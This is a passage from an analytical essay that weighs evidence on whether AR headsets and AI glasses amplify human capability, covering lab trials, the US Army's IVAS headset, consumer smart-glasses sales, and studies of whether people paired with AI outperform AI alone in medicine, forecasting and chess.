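
The assistant performed perfectly when nothing had gone wrong, but an ordinary checklist would also have been enough then. It was better at noticing problems (2.52 out of 3 overall) than at choosing the right action (1.74 out of 3). One vehicle fault needed a 13-step restart with the switches in the correct order. The researchers chose a small model partly because it responds quickly, and a stronger one might do much better. They also tested the complete system with people at NASA's Johnson Space Center in May 2026, but had not published the full results when the paper appeared that July.

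Some studies have tested headset guides that use language models. *RegulAR* (2026) had participants in a campus kitchen complete one task with the new system and one with a simpler AI guide. Both guides used the same documents, camera view, headset and language model, but only RegulAR kept a map of the task showing which steps the person had finished and which could come next. *Guided Reality* (2025) compared several kinds of generated visual guidance with a plain yellow arrow, in tasks of seven steps. These comparisons can help designers choose between AR guides, but they can't show whether any of them is better than a printed recipe. In the Guided Reality study, everyone doing a given task also followed the same plan, which the system had generated in advance. This made the comparison consistent, but it meant the language model couldn't produce a bad plan while someone was following it.

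Conversation is harder to score than cooking. *ChatAR* (Fujimoto, 2025) describes a system that picks out keywords from the wearer's speech, gets related facts from GPT-4o and displays them over the other person's face. Because it processes only the wearer's speech, someone whose companion mentions camping has to repeat the word ("Oh, camping?") to get help. In the test, 16 students each had two-minute conversations about hobbies with a headset wearer who knew little about them, once with the system on and once with it off.

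The students rated the conversations about equally smooth with the system (5.8 out of 7) and without it (5.9). They rated conversations with the system as livelier (5.8 compared with 5.1) and took more speaking turns in them (7.6 compared with 6.2). One student complained that the topic had changed before he had finished, because the wearer had brought up a fact that had just appeared.

The experimenter wore the system in every conversation, was practised with it and knew when it was on. He could have been livelier at those times without meaning to, so the gain in excitement, which was barely statistically significant, is weak evidence. The experiment also measured the impression he made on the students, not how much he knew about their hobbies. Fujimoto worried that regular users might give others a false idea of their knowledge.

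It also provides little evidence about glasses as a memory aid, which is what the startup Halo promises. To test that, researchers would have to ask wearers what was said in a conversation a day or a week earlier, both with the glasses and without them. Wearers who can search an accurate transcript should easily do better on names and dates. But a high score with the glasses on would not show how much they remember without them. They might remember less than someone who took notes by hand, or more because they paid closer attention to the conversation.

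### The cost in attention

Attentional tunnelling is the tendency to focus on one display or task for too long and neglect others that matter, as when a technician keeps watching the arrow on the strainer. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view because one's attention is elsewhere, as when the technician looks straight at the valve beside the strainer and doesn't notice that it has begun to spray water.

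A transparent display doesn't solve either problem. A head-up display shows information in the user's line of sight so that a driver, for instance, doesn't have to look down at the dashboard. But a driver can see the road through the text without paying attention to the road. Gallardo and colleagues report that in a 2024 experiment by Lee and others, denser car displays reduced people's awareness of what was further away. For this reason, the astronaut display that Gallardo's team designed shows one card at a time, with only a goal, a task and a way to check that the task is done.

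In a separate experiment, Fujimoto measured how long the students took to read on a headset. They took turns wearing it and silently read a text of about 130 Japanese characters, which he equates to 200 to 300 characters of English. They had to read quickly while behaving as though they were in a conversation, and they took 22 to 24 seconds. That is about 8 to 14 English characters a second, well below the 28 to 45 that Zheng and Meister give for ordinary reading. One such text would take up about a fifth of a two-minute conversation.

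Fujimoto's design hides some of this from the other person. When the text stayed in a fixed window beside the partner's head, partners thought the wearer was reading 51 per cent of the time. When it appeared over the partner's face and moved down now and then, as a person's gaze naturally does, the figure fell to 29 per cent. Wearers looked more attentive, but they took no less time to read the moving text and found it harder.

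A better approach might be to show less when the wearer is busy. *GazeMind* (2026), from Meta's Reality Labs and other institutions, uses a person's pupils, blinks and eye movements to estimate how hard they are thinking, so that glasses could hold back notifications at demanding moments. The researchers collected more than 10,000 ratings of mental effort from 152 people, and their system predicted these ratings over 20 per cent better than earlier methods. They did not test whether people noticed more or made fewer mistakes when glasses acted on the predictions. Holding back a message about lunch is helpful, but the technician most needs a warning about rising pressure when they are concentrating on something else.

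Rosenberg's early fixtures avoided part of the problem because people felt or heard them, which left their eyes free. He also suggested that visual fixtures could act as filters to block distractions. This might help a surgeon concentrate, but whoever designs the filter has to know in advance what will be a distraction, and unexpected bleeding could easily look like one.

Experiments that record only time and errors on the main task won't show whether an overlay makes people overlook other things around them. They may even make this inattention look like a benefit, since a person who ignores everything except the arrow will probably finish sooner. Well-controlled conditions can also hide the problem. Gürerk and colleagues arranged for the training centre to limit noise and keep other people out, and an expert made sure that the apprentices concentrated on their windscreens. That was the right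 way to compare two displays, but it removed most of the things that a distracted worker might have failed to notice. To measure the inattention, an experimenter would have to stage an unexpected event, such as a leak from a nearby pipe, and compare how many people notice it with and without the overlay.

### Which gain the amplification argument needs

These trials show most clearly that overlays help people carry out a known procedure faster and with fewer mistakes. But the argument that AI progress makes the wearer more capable also depends on wearers recognising bad advice. Trials that use a procedure known to be correct can't test this, because they only measure how reliably people follow good instructions.

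Following good instructions is part of amplification. An AI's knowledge of which bolt to turn is of little use until someone turns it, and overlays seem to be a good way to show that person what to do. But the astronaut assistant did worst on vehicle faults and borderline readings, where an expert's judgement would also be most valuable. Catching bad advice matters much more on such problems, and the inexperienced workers who gained most in the naval trial are probably also the least able to notice a wrong instruction.

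A guide that shows someone the right order for a set of bolts may be useful, but it comes close to the isolated tricks that Engelbart did not count as augmenting human intellect. To test his kind of amplification, researchers could give technicians pumps with faults that appear in no manual, along with an assistant that is sometimes wrong, and compare how many faults they diagnose with and without the glasses. A technician who did better with the glasses would have shown more than an ability to follow steps, although the assistant might still have done most of the reasoning.

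An experiment like that would also have to be large and long. *Toward a Full-Stack Framework for Industrial Augmented Reality* notes that few studies report whether people keep their skills, whether a whole production line makes more, or whether the benefits extend beyond the task they practised. Small trials are even worse at detecting rare harms. If 20 people use a device and none has a serious accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as 14 per cent per person, because a rate that high would produce no accidents among 20 people about one time in 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). An employer planning to give glasses to 2,000 technicians could not tell from such a trial whether to expect no serious accidents or as many as 280.

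## What happened when the devices left the laboratory

A trial with 20 people can't show an employer how well a headset would work for 2,000 people over several years. The commercial and military record gives some idea, although it rarely includes a proper comparison and much of it comes from people with something to sell. In 2015 Dmello thought that people wearing headsets such as HoloLens might soon be thinking at a superhuman level. His prediction is easy to check against this record because he named a device.

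### HoloLens from launch to last orders

Microsoft stopped making the first HoloLens in 2018, two years after its release, according to UploadVR's *Microsoft Is Discontinuing HoloLens 2, With No Replacement*. HoloLens 2 followed in 2019 with a wider field of view, eye tracking and better hand tracking. It started at $3,500, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Microsoft is discontinuing its HoloLens mixed reality headsets*.

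Microsoft had stopped making the HoloLens 2 by 1 October 2024, as Foley (2024) reports in *HoloLens to Be Discontinued in 2027*. It told business partners that this was their last chance to buy and that the remaining stock would go to whoever ordered first, according to Road to VR's *Microsoft Discontinues HoloLens 2, Support to End in 2027*. Microsoft announced no successor but planned to keep investing in mixed reality, partly through other companies' hardware such as Meta's Quest headsets.

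Researchers got useful results with HoloLens before Microsoft discontinued it. But a $3,500 headset has to be much better than a tablet to justify its price, and the eight operators who tried both in 2022 preferred the tablet.

### The Army's headset

The US Army had the most ambitious plans for HoloLens. In November 2018 it signed an agreement with Microsoft, worth up to $22 billion over ten years, to develop a combat version called the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS). The Congressional Research Service's *Army’s Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026) gives the history. Each soldier would wear a see-through display with thermal and low-light cameras, a compass and mapping software, and would carry a small computer, a radio and three batteries. The display would also show the view from the weapon's sight, sent over a wireless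 link. The Army planned to equip more than 100,000 soldiers.

The most informative test took place at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in mid-2022. *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, part of the annual report by the Pentagon's weapons-testing office (DOT&E), describes the test. Soldiers carried out two 72-hour missions with IVAS 1.0 and one with their existing equipment, which included night-vision goggles and Nett Warrior, a smartphone-based system for maps and messages. They also used both sets of equipment on three firing ranges, by day and by night.

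The infantry company accomplished its missions more successfully with its existing equipment than with the IVAS headset. When soldiers moved and fired in pairs on a range, they hit fewer targets with IVAS and took longer to engage them. Most soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as disorientation, eyestrain, headache, nausea or neck strain. Among those who felt discomfort, more than 80 per cent had symptoms in less than three hours, according to Stars and Stripes (2022).

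Three missions are too few for a precise comparison, and the soldiers knew their old equipment much better. DOT&E wrote the following year that it could not formally determine whether IVAS 1.0 was effective, because the headset did not represent the version the Army planned to put into full production. But unfamiliarity doesn't easily explain some of the serious complaints. Soldiers said the headset worked poorly in low light, cut off their peripheral vision and left them unable to tell friend from foe.

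The Defense Department inspector general's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) had already found that programme officials surveyed soldiers repeatedly but never set a minimum level of acceptance. Without one, the auditors wrote, the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on a system that soldiers might not want to use.

The Army replied that this was the contract's ceiling, not a planned expense. It also argued that soldiers had been slow to accept night-vision goggles, machine guns and the motor vehicles that replaced horses. These examples are a fair warning against judging a new device by its first reviews. But they don't show which unpopular devices will prove useful, and a measured loss of performance is a bad sign.

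Microsoft and the Army then tried to fix the headset. Version 1.1 had a better low-light sensor. Version 1.2 had a redesigned display, with a 60-degree field of view instead of 70. The programme office tried out version 1.2 in 2024, but DOT&E notes that these events were not meant to reproduce operational conditions. The proper assessment was due in April 2025, but that month the Army cancelled it and approved Microsoft's request to hand the contract to Anduril, a defence company. DOT&E recorded that the Army would not test, produce or field any version of IVAS.

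Accounts of the headset's last version, 1.2, differ, and no full field test has settled the matter. An Army spokesperson said that more than 400 prototypes had sufficiently improved reliability and low-light performance but cost too much to produce at scale, according to Task & Purpose's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won’t use them*. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found that version 1.2 did not adequately address the problems users had reported, including the weight on their helmets, according to Army Times (2026).

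The Army bought nearly 10,000 headsets of the earlier versions. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) reports that they will go into storage, apart from some that the Army may use for testing. GAO estimates that the programme cost $1.8 billion, or roughly $180,000 per headset. Most of that went on things other than the headsets, since Task & Purpose's *The Army's futuristic new goggles actually make soldiers less lethal* gives a price of $46,000 each for version 1.0.

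The Army is trying again under the name Soldier Borne Mission Command. In 2025 it awarded prototype contracts worth $159 million to Anduril and $195 million to the startup Rivet. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that Elbit Systems of America is a third contractor, and that Anduril had delivered its first systems by August 2026 and tested them with the 75th Ranger Regiment. Anduril's next version will widen the horizontal field of view by almost 70 per cent, according to Defense Daily's *Anduril Details Upgraded Tech For SBMC Phase 2*. Tests should begin in early 2027, and the Army may choose between the contractors in 2028.

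Rivet chose toughened smart glasses instead of a bulky headset. By October 2026 it had delivered 70 prototypes, its chief executive, Dave Marra, said in Military Times' *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (2026). The long-term goal is for soldiers to use the glasses to command AI agents that would control robots and drones, but they cannot do this yet.

When Anduril announced its contract, it promised soldiers "superhuman perception and decision-making capabilities". Dmello had predicted superhuman thinking a decade earlier. Congress is more cautious this time. A House subcommittee has proposed a GAO review of how the Army is buying the new system, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Wants Closer Look At Army’s SBMC Program*.

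### Dmello's police officer

The nearest American counterpart to Dmello's officer, who sees a suspect's record and likely escape routes, is a soldier wearing an IVAS headset at the Mexican border. Soldiers told Task & Purpose in August 2025 that they wore the headsets on patrols coordinated with border patrol agents, and the Army confirmed in June 2026 that prototypes of version 1.2 had been used there.

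Neither the soldiers nor the Army gave figures for people found, people missed or mistakes. A headset with thermal and low-light cameras may well help a patrol notice somebody in the dark, but Dmello's officer needs to know who that person is and what they have done, which is much harder.

Police in China have tried something closer to his example. In February 2018, Chinese state media reported that railway police in Zhengzhou had used face-recognition glasses to catch seven people wanted for crimes and 26 travelling under false identities. These figures, which came from the authorities themselves, show that the glasses can produce a correct match, but not how many innocent travellers the police stopped.

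That number could be large even if the software rarely makes a mistake. Suppose that 50,000 people pass through a station in a day and five of them are wanted. The glasses recognise 90 per cent of wanted people and wrongly flag one in a thousand of everyone else. They would produce an average of 4.5 correct alerts and about 50 false ones a day, so roughly eleven in twelve alerts would be false. Officers can correct these mistakes by checking each traveller's papers, which causes some delay, but they may not get the chance if they read "dangerous" on a lens and reach for a weapon.

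A headset also has to receive the right data. The Congressional Research Service warns that an adversary who took control of the Army's new system could make it misidentify people, leading soldiers to shoot at their own side or at civilians. Dmello's officer would face the same danger from a hacked database, and a more ordinary one from an outdated database. There seem to be no public field results for predicting a suspect's escape route.

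### Glasses at work

Employers have reported better results than the Army, mostly on narrower jobs. In a warehouse, glasses can show a worker which shelf to go to and how many items to take. The logistics company DHL said in 2015 that a pilot of this kind in the Netherlands had made picking 25 per cent more efficient. Boeing later claimed that giving workers instructions on Google Glass, instead of on a laptop or paper, cut the production time for aircraft wiring by a quarter.

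Both gains are plausible, since they are about the size that controlled trials have found for known procedures. But the figures come from the employers, who had chosen the technology and were pleased to publicise it, and companies seldom publicise failed pilots. Workers may also speed up for a few weeks because managers are watching, or because somebody reorganised the shelves or rewrote the instructions when the glasses arrived.

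In remote support, an expert elsewhere watches through the wearer's camera and explains what to do, so much of the additional intelligence belongs to the expert. This can save days for a factory that would otherwise fly in an engineer, but a video call on a phone would save the same flight. The glasses' only advantages over the phone are that they leave both of the wearer's hands free and give the expert a steadier view, and figures for avoided travel don't measure either benefit.

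Rivet is now adapting its military glasses for aircraft and vehicle maintenance and for aerospace manufacturing. Marra told Military Times that the glasses would show trained people the correct steps for jobs they don't do every day, when a step is easy to overlook. The aim isn't to turn an infantryman into a mechanic, he said. This claim is more modest than Dmello's and fits the trials better, but it is still a sales pitch without published results.

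### Seven million pairs

The first widely known consumer product was Google Glass, which cost $1,500 in 2013 and earned its wearers the name "Glassholes". Google later sold a version for workplaces until March 2023. In The Business Times' *The rose-tinted inevitability of smart glasses* (2026), a columnist who laughed at Google Glass now expects to buy a pair of smart glasses. EssilorLuxottica, the maker of Ray-Ban, sold more than seven million pairs of Meta AI glasses in 2025, compared with two million in 2023 and 2024 combined.

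Other companies besides Meta also found buyers. Gao and colleagues cite figures from Counterpoint Research, a market-research firm, showing that worldwide shipments of smart glasses without displays rose by 210 per cent in 2024. Shipments more than doubled again in 2025. Another firm, IDC, expects annual shipments of these glasses to double between 2026 and 2030, and shipments of see-through glasses that overlay digital information to quadruple. These forecasts may prove wrong, as did the Army's expectation in 2018 that it would equip more than 100,000 soldiers.

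Google and Samsung, the latest companies to join in, opened preorders on 12 November 2026 for glasses called Intelligent Eyewear, which go on sale in the United States and South Korea on 10 December. The Korea Times' *Preorders open for Samsung, Google, Gentle Monster smart glasses* (2026) lists 30 models, starting at $395. International Business Times' *Google and Samsung Open Preorders for Gemini Smart Glasses From $395* reports that they have a camera and speakers but no display. A paired phone shares the processing. Mehta's *You can finally pre-order Samsung’s smart glasses with Android XR* (2026) reports that the glasses work with iPhones but so far with only a handful of Samsung and Google phones.

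Wearers can ask Google's Gemini assistant about what they are looking at, check a calendar, add an item to a shopping list or hear a translation from more than 70 languages. A feature called Guided Vision describes the surroundings aloud for people who are blind or have low vision, much as Zheng and Meister recommended, and could make a large difference to them. The glasses would not help Dmello's officer, because Samsung says that on-device processing prevents Gemini from identifying people's faces.

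Dmello's 2015 forecast came true in an unexpected form, and it was more accurate about wearable AI than about AR. People bought wearable AI, mostly in glasses without a display, while the 3D headset that was supposed to deliver it went out of production.

None of this shows that seven million people think better. A sales figure doesn't distinguish glasses worn every day from glasses left in a drawer, or people who consult the assistant from people who like taking photographs without holding a phone. In the interview that Lake reported, Zuckerberg's example of the benefits was taking business calls on a jet ski without the other person noticing. He credited the microphone in the nose pad, which seems to make the glasses an excellent headset but doesn't amplify the wearer's intelligence.

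Some companies do promise help with thinking. In an opinion article for The Signal, the philosopher Matthew Brophy collects their claims with some alarm. Even Realities sells glasses that analyse a conversation and display suggested answers, and MemoMind charges $19.99 a month for a searchable memory of past ones. The chief executive of Viture, another maker, said his glasses detected him shouting criticism at his ten-year-old son during tennis tournaments and sent him an unprompted message to stop and be supportive. If the account is accurate, the glasses improved his behaviour, at least that day, but it is a single account from someone who sells them.

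A large manufacturer could gather better evidence without much difficulty. It could report how many buyers still wear their glasses after a year, how often they ask for help with a problem rather than for music, and how often that help is right. The accuracy figure would need an independent check, because owners may never discover that an answer was wrong.

### What longer use adds to the trials

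The apprentices in Zaragoza wore their displays for less than an hour at a time, and many of the soldiers at Fort Bragg would have seemed fine after an hour too. Discomfort that builds up slowly hardly affects a short trial, but it determines whether a technician keeps the device on until lunch. Weight is a large part of the problem, and Anduril has moved the battery of its EagleEye headset from the helmet to a chest plate to relieve the wearer's neck. Google and Samsung's glasses weigh only about 41 grams, around ten grams less than Ray-Ban Meta Wayfarers, according to Tom's Guide's *Google and Samsung’s AI glasses just launched starting at $449*. They are that light partly because they have no display, so they can't display an arrow pointing at a valve.

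Battery life presents a similar choice. The makers claim the new glasses last up to nine hours on a charge. That would cover a shift, but such figures are usually based on lighter use than running the camera and assistant constantly. The charging case holds about seven more charges, but a technician can't wear the glasses while they charge in it.

Reliability matters more when people work together. DOT&E measures it as the average time between failures serious enough to make the system unusable. Suppose a headset fails at random, on average once in every 100 hours. Its chance of lasting a 72-hour mission without failing is e^(−72/100), or about 49 per cent. The chance that all nine headsets in a squad last the mission is 0.49⁹, or roughly one in 600. The squad therefore has to keep its old equipment and stay practised with it, so the soldiers carry more than they did before they had headsets.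 A technician who works alone depends on only one pair of glasses, but also needs a way to finish the job if they fail.

Programme officials told the Pentagon's auditors that soldiers wouldn't use IVAS unless they loved it and found that it greatly helped the mission. That is a higher standard than most trials apply. Trial participants wear whatever the researcher gives them, but workers decide every morning whether the benefit justifies the trouble. If AR cuts the time needed to replace a pump seal by 30 per cent, a technician who spends an hour a day on such jobs saves 18 minutes. Charging, pairing and cleaning the headset could take up much of that time, and the headset will probably stay in its box on days when there is no seal to replace.

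Even people who accept a device can keep using it only while somebody supports it. Software support for HoloLens 2 ends on 31 December 2027, eight years after its release, and the equipment that technicians maintain with it, such as a water pump, can easily last longer than that. A plant that built its maintenance procedures around the headset will have to move them to another company's device and retrain its technicians.

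## Whether a person with AI does better than AI alone

To find out whether a person with AI does better than AI alone, researchers have to test the person, the AI and the pair on the same task. They look for complementarity, which means the pair does better than either one alone. An employer deciding whether to buy AI glasses will probably compare technicians who wear them with technicians who don't, but that comparison can't show whether the technician improves on the AI, because it doesn't test the AI alone.

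### What the meta-analyses found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. Many of the experiments tried several set-ups or measures, which gave 370 effect sizes. Each effect size is a Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, so results from tasks scored in different ways can be combined.

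On average, people with AI beat people without it by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The pair beat the person alone by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

One study in the collection used the same set-up for different tasks, with an AI that was equally accurate in both of these:

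| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That skill would matter a lot because the person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems they examined. Their explanation is plausible but untested. It is discouraging for anyone who hopes to catch up with a machine by wearing AI glasses, because people who are behind the AI at a task are the most likely to make its answers worse.

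The type of task mattered too. Pairs did worse than the better partner when they had to choose among fixed options (−0.27). When they had to create something, such as text or an image, they did slightly better than that partner (+0.19), although this figure comes from only 34 effect sizes and the true average could be zero.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that these experiments predate the leading language models and mostly involved systems that sort things into categories. The results also varied enormously between experiments. Because the human-AI pair had to beat whichever partner scored higher in that experiment, luck raised the target slightly.

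*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same three researchers, repeats their analysis for generative AI. It covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first collection. People with AI again did better than people without it, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20. Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, so most researchers still aren't testing whether the person adds anything.

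Pairs came closer to outperforming both the person alone and the AI alone when the two handled different parts of the task. This was an exploratory finding, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

### Doctors with stronger models

Medicine has some of the most careful tests, because doctors can work through written cases that specialists have already assessed. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors. Those who could consult a language model scored 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with only their usual resources scored 74. Access to the model hardly helped the doctors, even though the model alone scored 16 points higher than those working without it.

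Later trials found more benefit from combining doctors with AI. In a 2025 Stanford study, doctors with a chatbot made better treatment decisions than doctors with search engines and reference works, and did as well as the chatbot alone. Medical Economics' *AI chatbots enhance physician decision-making but don't replace it* calls this a synergistic effect, but the tie means the test detected no benefit from adding a doctor to the chatbot.

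*From Tool to Teammate* tested a chatbot designed for collaboration, which compared its diagnosis with the doctor's and wrote a critique. Doctors scored 9.9 points higher than with conventional resources when the AI gave its opinion first, and 6.8 points higher when it went second. But according to *AI Consilium* (2026), the trial did not show that doctors with the AI did better than the AI alone.

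Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) have since added a trial with a much stronger model, GPT-5.4, to *First, do NOHARM*. They asked 101 American doctors to write treatment plans for six cases each, based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions by how much they would help or harm the patient. The doctors did better with AI than without it but still scored below the leading models alone. Those who used the chatbot averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it and left out many of its good suggestions.

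If the doctors had added every suggestion from the chatbot to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the chatbot's or the doctors' own. The doctors had evidently thought of useful things that were missing from the chatbot's plans. But nobody produced those combined plans, and a doctor who copies out every suggestion isn't exercising much judgement. The scoring also rewards thorough plans, since omissions made up more than 80 per cent of the AI systems' severe errors. The trial shows that complementarity was possible, but the doctors didn't achieve it.

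Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the medical evidence in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* and found that doctors with AI did not consistently do better than AI alone, though they called the evidence preliminary. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, a review of 52 health-care studies by Liu and others also found that people and AI together outperformed either one alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other.

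Some studies find that a person with AI does better than either alone. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, doctors edited an AI's explanations of end-of-life care. Health professionals gave 85 per cent of the edited explanations a score of 4 or more for medical validity, compared with 65 per cent of the explanations doctors wrote alone and 53 per cent of the AI's unedited ones. This fits the earlier pattern, since the task was writing and the AI was no better at it than the doctors.

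Software can also combine the judgments of people and AI. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* describes a 2025 study by Zöller and others that pooled diagnoses from doctors and five language models on more than 2,000 cases and found that mixed groups were the most accurate. In *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound*, a formula that gave equal weight to the AI and a senior clinician was right 98.1 per cent of the time, compared with 96.8 per cent for the clinicians alone and 97 per cent for the AI alone. The AI's figure is an average over several sets of images, so it is not exactly comparable with the combined figure. Human opinions were useful in both studies, but no person decided when to overrule the AI.

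In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel and Khosla (2026) go further than most of this evidence allows. They argue that AI alone is likely to be better at the thinking parts of medicine than doctors, with or without AI, and that people who try to correct it will probably make its decisions worse. Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist, and his firm's website promotes the essay. Ranji replies in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that medicine's long experience of trying to improve quality is a reason for caution. He also worked on the NOHARM trial, whose results are rather favourable to Emanuel and Khosla's argument. But good scores on written cases don't show that patients' health would improve, and *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that such tests don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice.

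### Forecasting, programming and research

Forecasting shows how quickly the stronger partner can change. In February, the forecasting tournament organiser Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and might stay ahead until mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. An analysis in July had already put AI level with superforecasters, people who have been exceptionally accurate at prediction.

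Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. It adds that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. Therefore, some of the people who lost to AI were probably using it too.

A small pilot, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), compared different ways of working with AI. Lower scores are better:

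| Who made the forecast | Number of people | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | – | 5.5 |
| People who largely let the AI do it | 24 | 10.4 |
| People alone | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who used AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |

The last group did worst, even though many people would consider its approach the responsible one. But it had only nine members, who may have been weaker forecasters to begin with. In a preregistered study reported in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), AI help made human forecasts more accurate, even when the assistant was prompted to be overconfident.

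Averaging people's forecasts with an AI's has had mixed results. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) tested predictions about new businesses and found that adding a human's judgements to the best model's did not improve them. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI that was less accurate than prediction markets but still added useful information to their forecasts. A less accurate forecaster can help if it makes different mistakes. People may also keep an advantage on some kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts still think AI is worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash.

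The best-known trial in programming did not test AI working alone. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks and chose at random which ones they could use AI for. The developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where AI was allowed, yet believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown may be out of date. The misjudgement is more worrying, because people who can't tell whether AI is helping them will struggle to decide when to use it.

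In scientific research, there is more theory than evidence about human-AI pairs. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists ways they can fail. For instance, a scientist may reject a correct suggestion because they don't understand it, or fail to step in when the AI meets an unfamiliar case.

### What happened in chess

Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997. A year later in León, Spain, he played Veselin Topalov in a match where both men could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month before. The computers seem to have cancelled out much of Kasparov's advantage, but the match didn't test whether either man was better than his computer.

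In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament let people and computers enter in any combination. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with several chess programs running on three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with a machine could matter more than a strong player or a strong machine. People have since cited the result as evidence that humans and AI do better together than either does alone.

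The advantage faded as chess programs improved, and by the late 2010s it was hard to show that a human partner added anything at normal playing speeds. No single event marks the change. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs and take days over a move, nearly every top-level game is now a draw. A human may still prevent an occasional mistake, but this no longer shows in the results.

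The evidence from the years when human-computer teams won is also weaker than its reputation suggests. Freestyle teams chose their own programs and hardware, and no organiser also entered each team's computers without the people. Cramton and Stephen compared the suggestions of several programs, a task software might have done without them. Small advantages also take many games to detect. Suppose a human-computer team wins 12 games in every 100 against a program, loses 8 and draws 80. Its average score is 0.52 points a game, and it would need about 500 games before its lead over an even score was twice the standard error, a usual test for ruling out luck. Chess is good evidence that complementarity can be temporary, but it gives little indication of how large the human contribution was or exactly when it ended.

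### When overriding the AI pays

The earlier formula for a wearer who takes advice treated catching a mistake and correcting it as one step. A technician may be sure that "check strainer" is wrong without knowing what is right, so it helps to separate them. Let *p* be the probability that the AI is right. The person overrides a right answer with probability *a* and a wrong one with probability *b*, and after overriding a wrong answer finds the right one with probability *c*. The pair is then right with probability

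*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*bc*

The AI alone is right with probability *p*, so the pair wins only if

*a* < (1 − *p*)*bc* / *p*

Suppose the technician catches half of the AI's mistakes (*b* = 0.5) and finds the right answer 70 per cent of the time after catching one (*c* = 0.7):

| AI is right | Limit on overriding right answers | Most the technician can add |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15% | 10.5 points |
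| 80% | 8.8% | 7 points |
| 90% | 3.9% | 3.5 points |
| 99% | 0.35% | 0.35 points |

If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the technician can override about one in 26 of its right answers before the pair does worse than the AI alone. At 99 per cent, the limit is about one in 280. A technician who accepts every answer without scrutiny, which Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender, only matches the AI's accuracy.

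*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to fill in the formula. In the study, 46 doctors each answered 16 questions about skin conditions, saw an AI's answer with extracts from its sources, and then answered again. The doctors were right in 521 of 736 decisions at first and in 608 after seeing the AI's answer, a large improvement. But the paper's counts imply that the AI was right in 644.

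When the AI was right, the doctors still ended up wrong in 67 of the 644 cases, or 10.4 per cent, usually because they kept their own answer. When the AI was wrong, they ended up right in 31 of the 92 cases, so *bc* was about 0.34. For the doctors to do better than the AI alone, *a* had to be below 31/644, or 4.8 per cent, but it was more than twice that. Someone who always knew whether to trust the doctor or the AI would have been right in 692 cases, 48 more than the AI alone.

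The doctors were less likely to resist bad advice when it looked well supported. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one seemed to. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a more convincing AI could reduce *b* even if it makes no fewer mistakes.

The AI in that trial used Llama 4 Scout, a fairly old model. The same system with GPT-5 scored 93 per cent on a larger set of similar questions. If the doctors corrected its mistakes at the same rate, their limit would fall to about 2.5 per cent.

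Two changes make the calculation more favourable to people. First, some mistakes are more harmful than others. If missing a dangerous fault is 20 times as harmful as overriding a right answer, which might only lead to an unnecessary inspection, the limit at 99 per cent rises from 0.35 to about 7 per cent. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), a doctor rejected an AI's advice to start a thyroid hormone before a test had confirmed the need for it, a correction that could outweigh several unnecessary checks.

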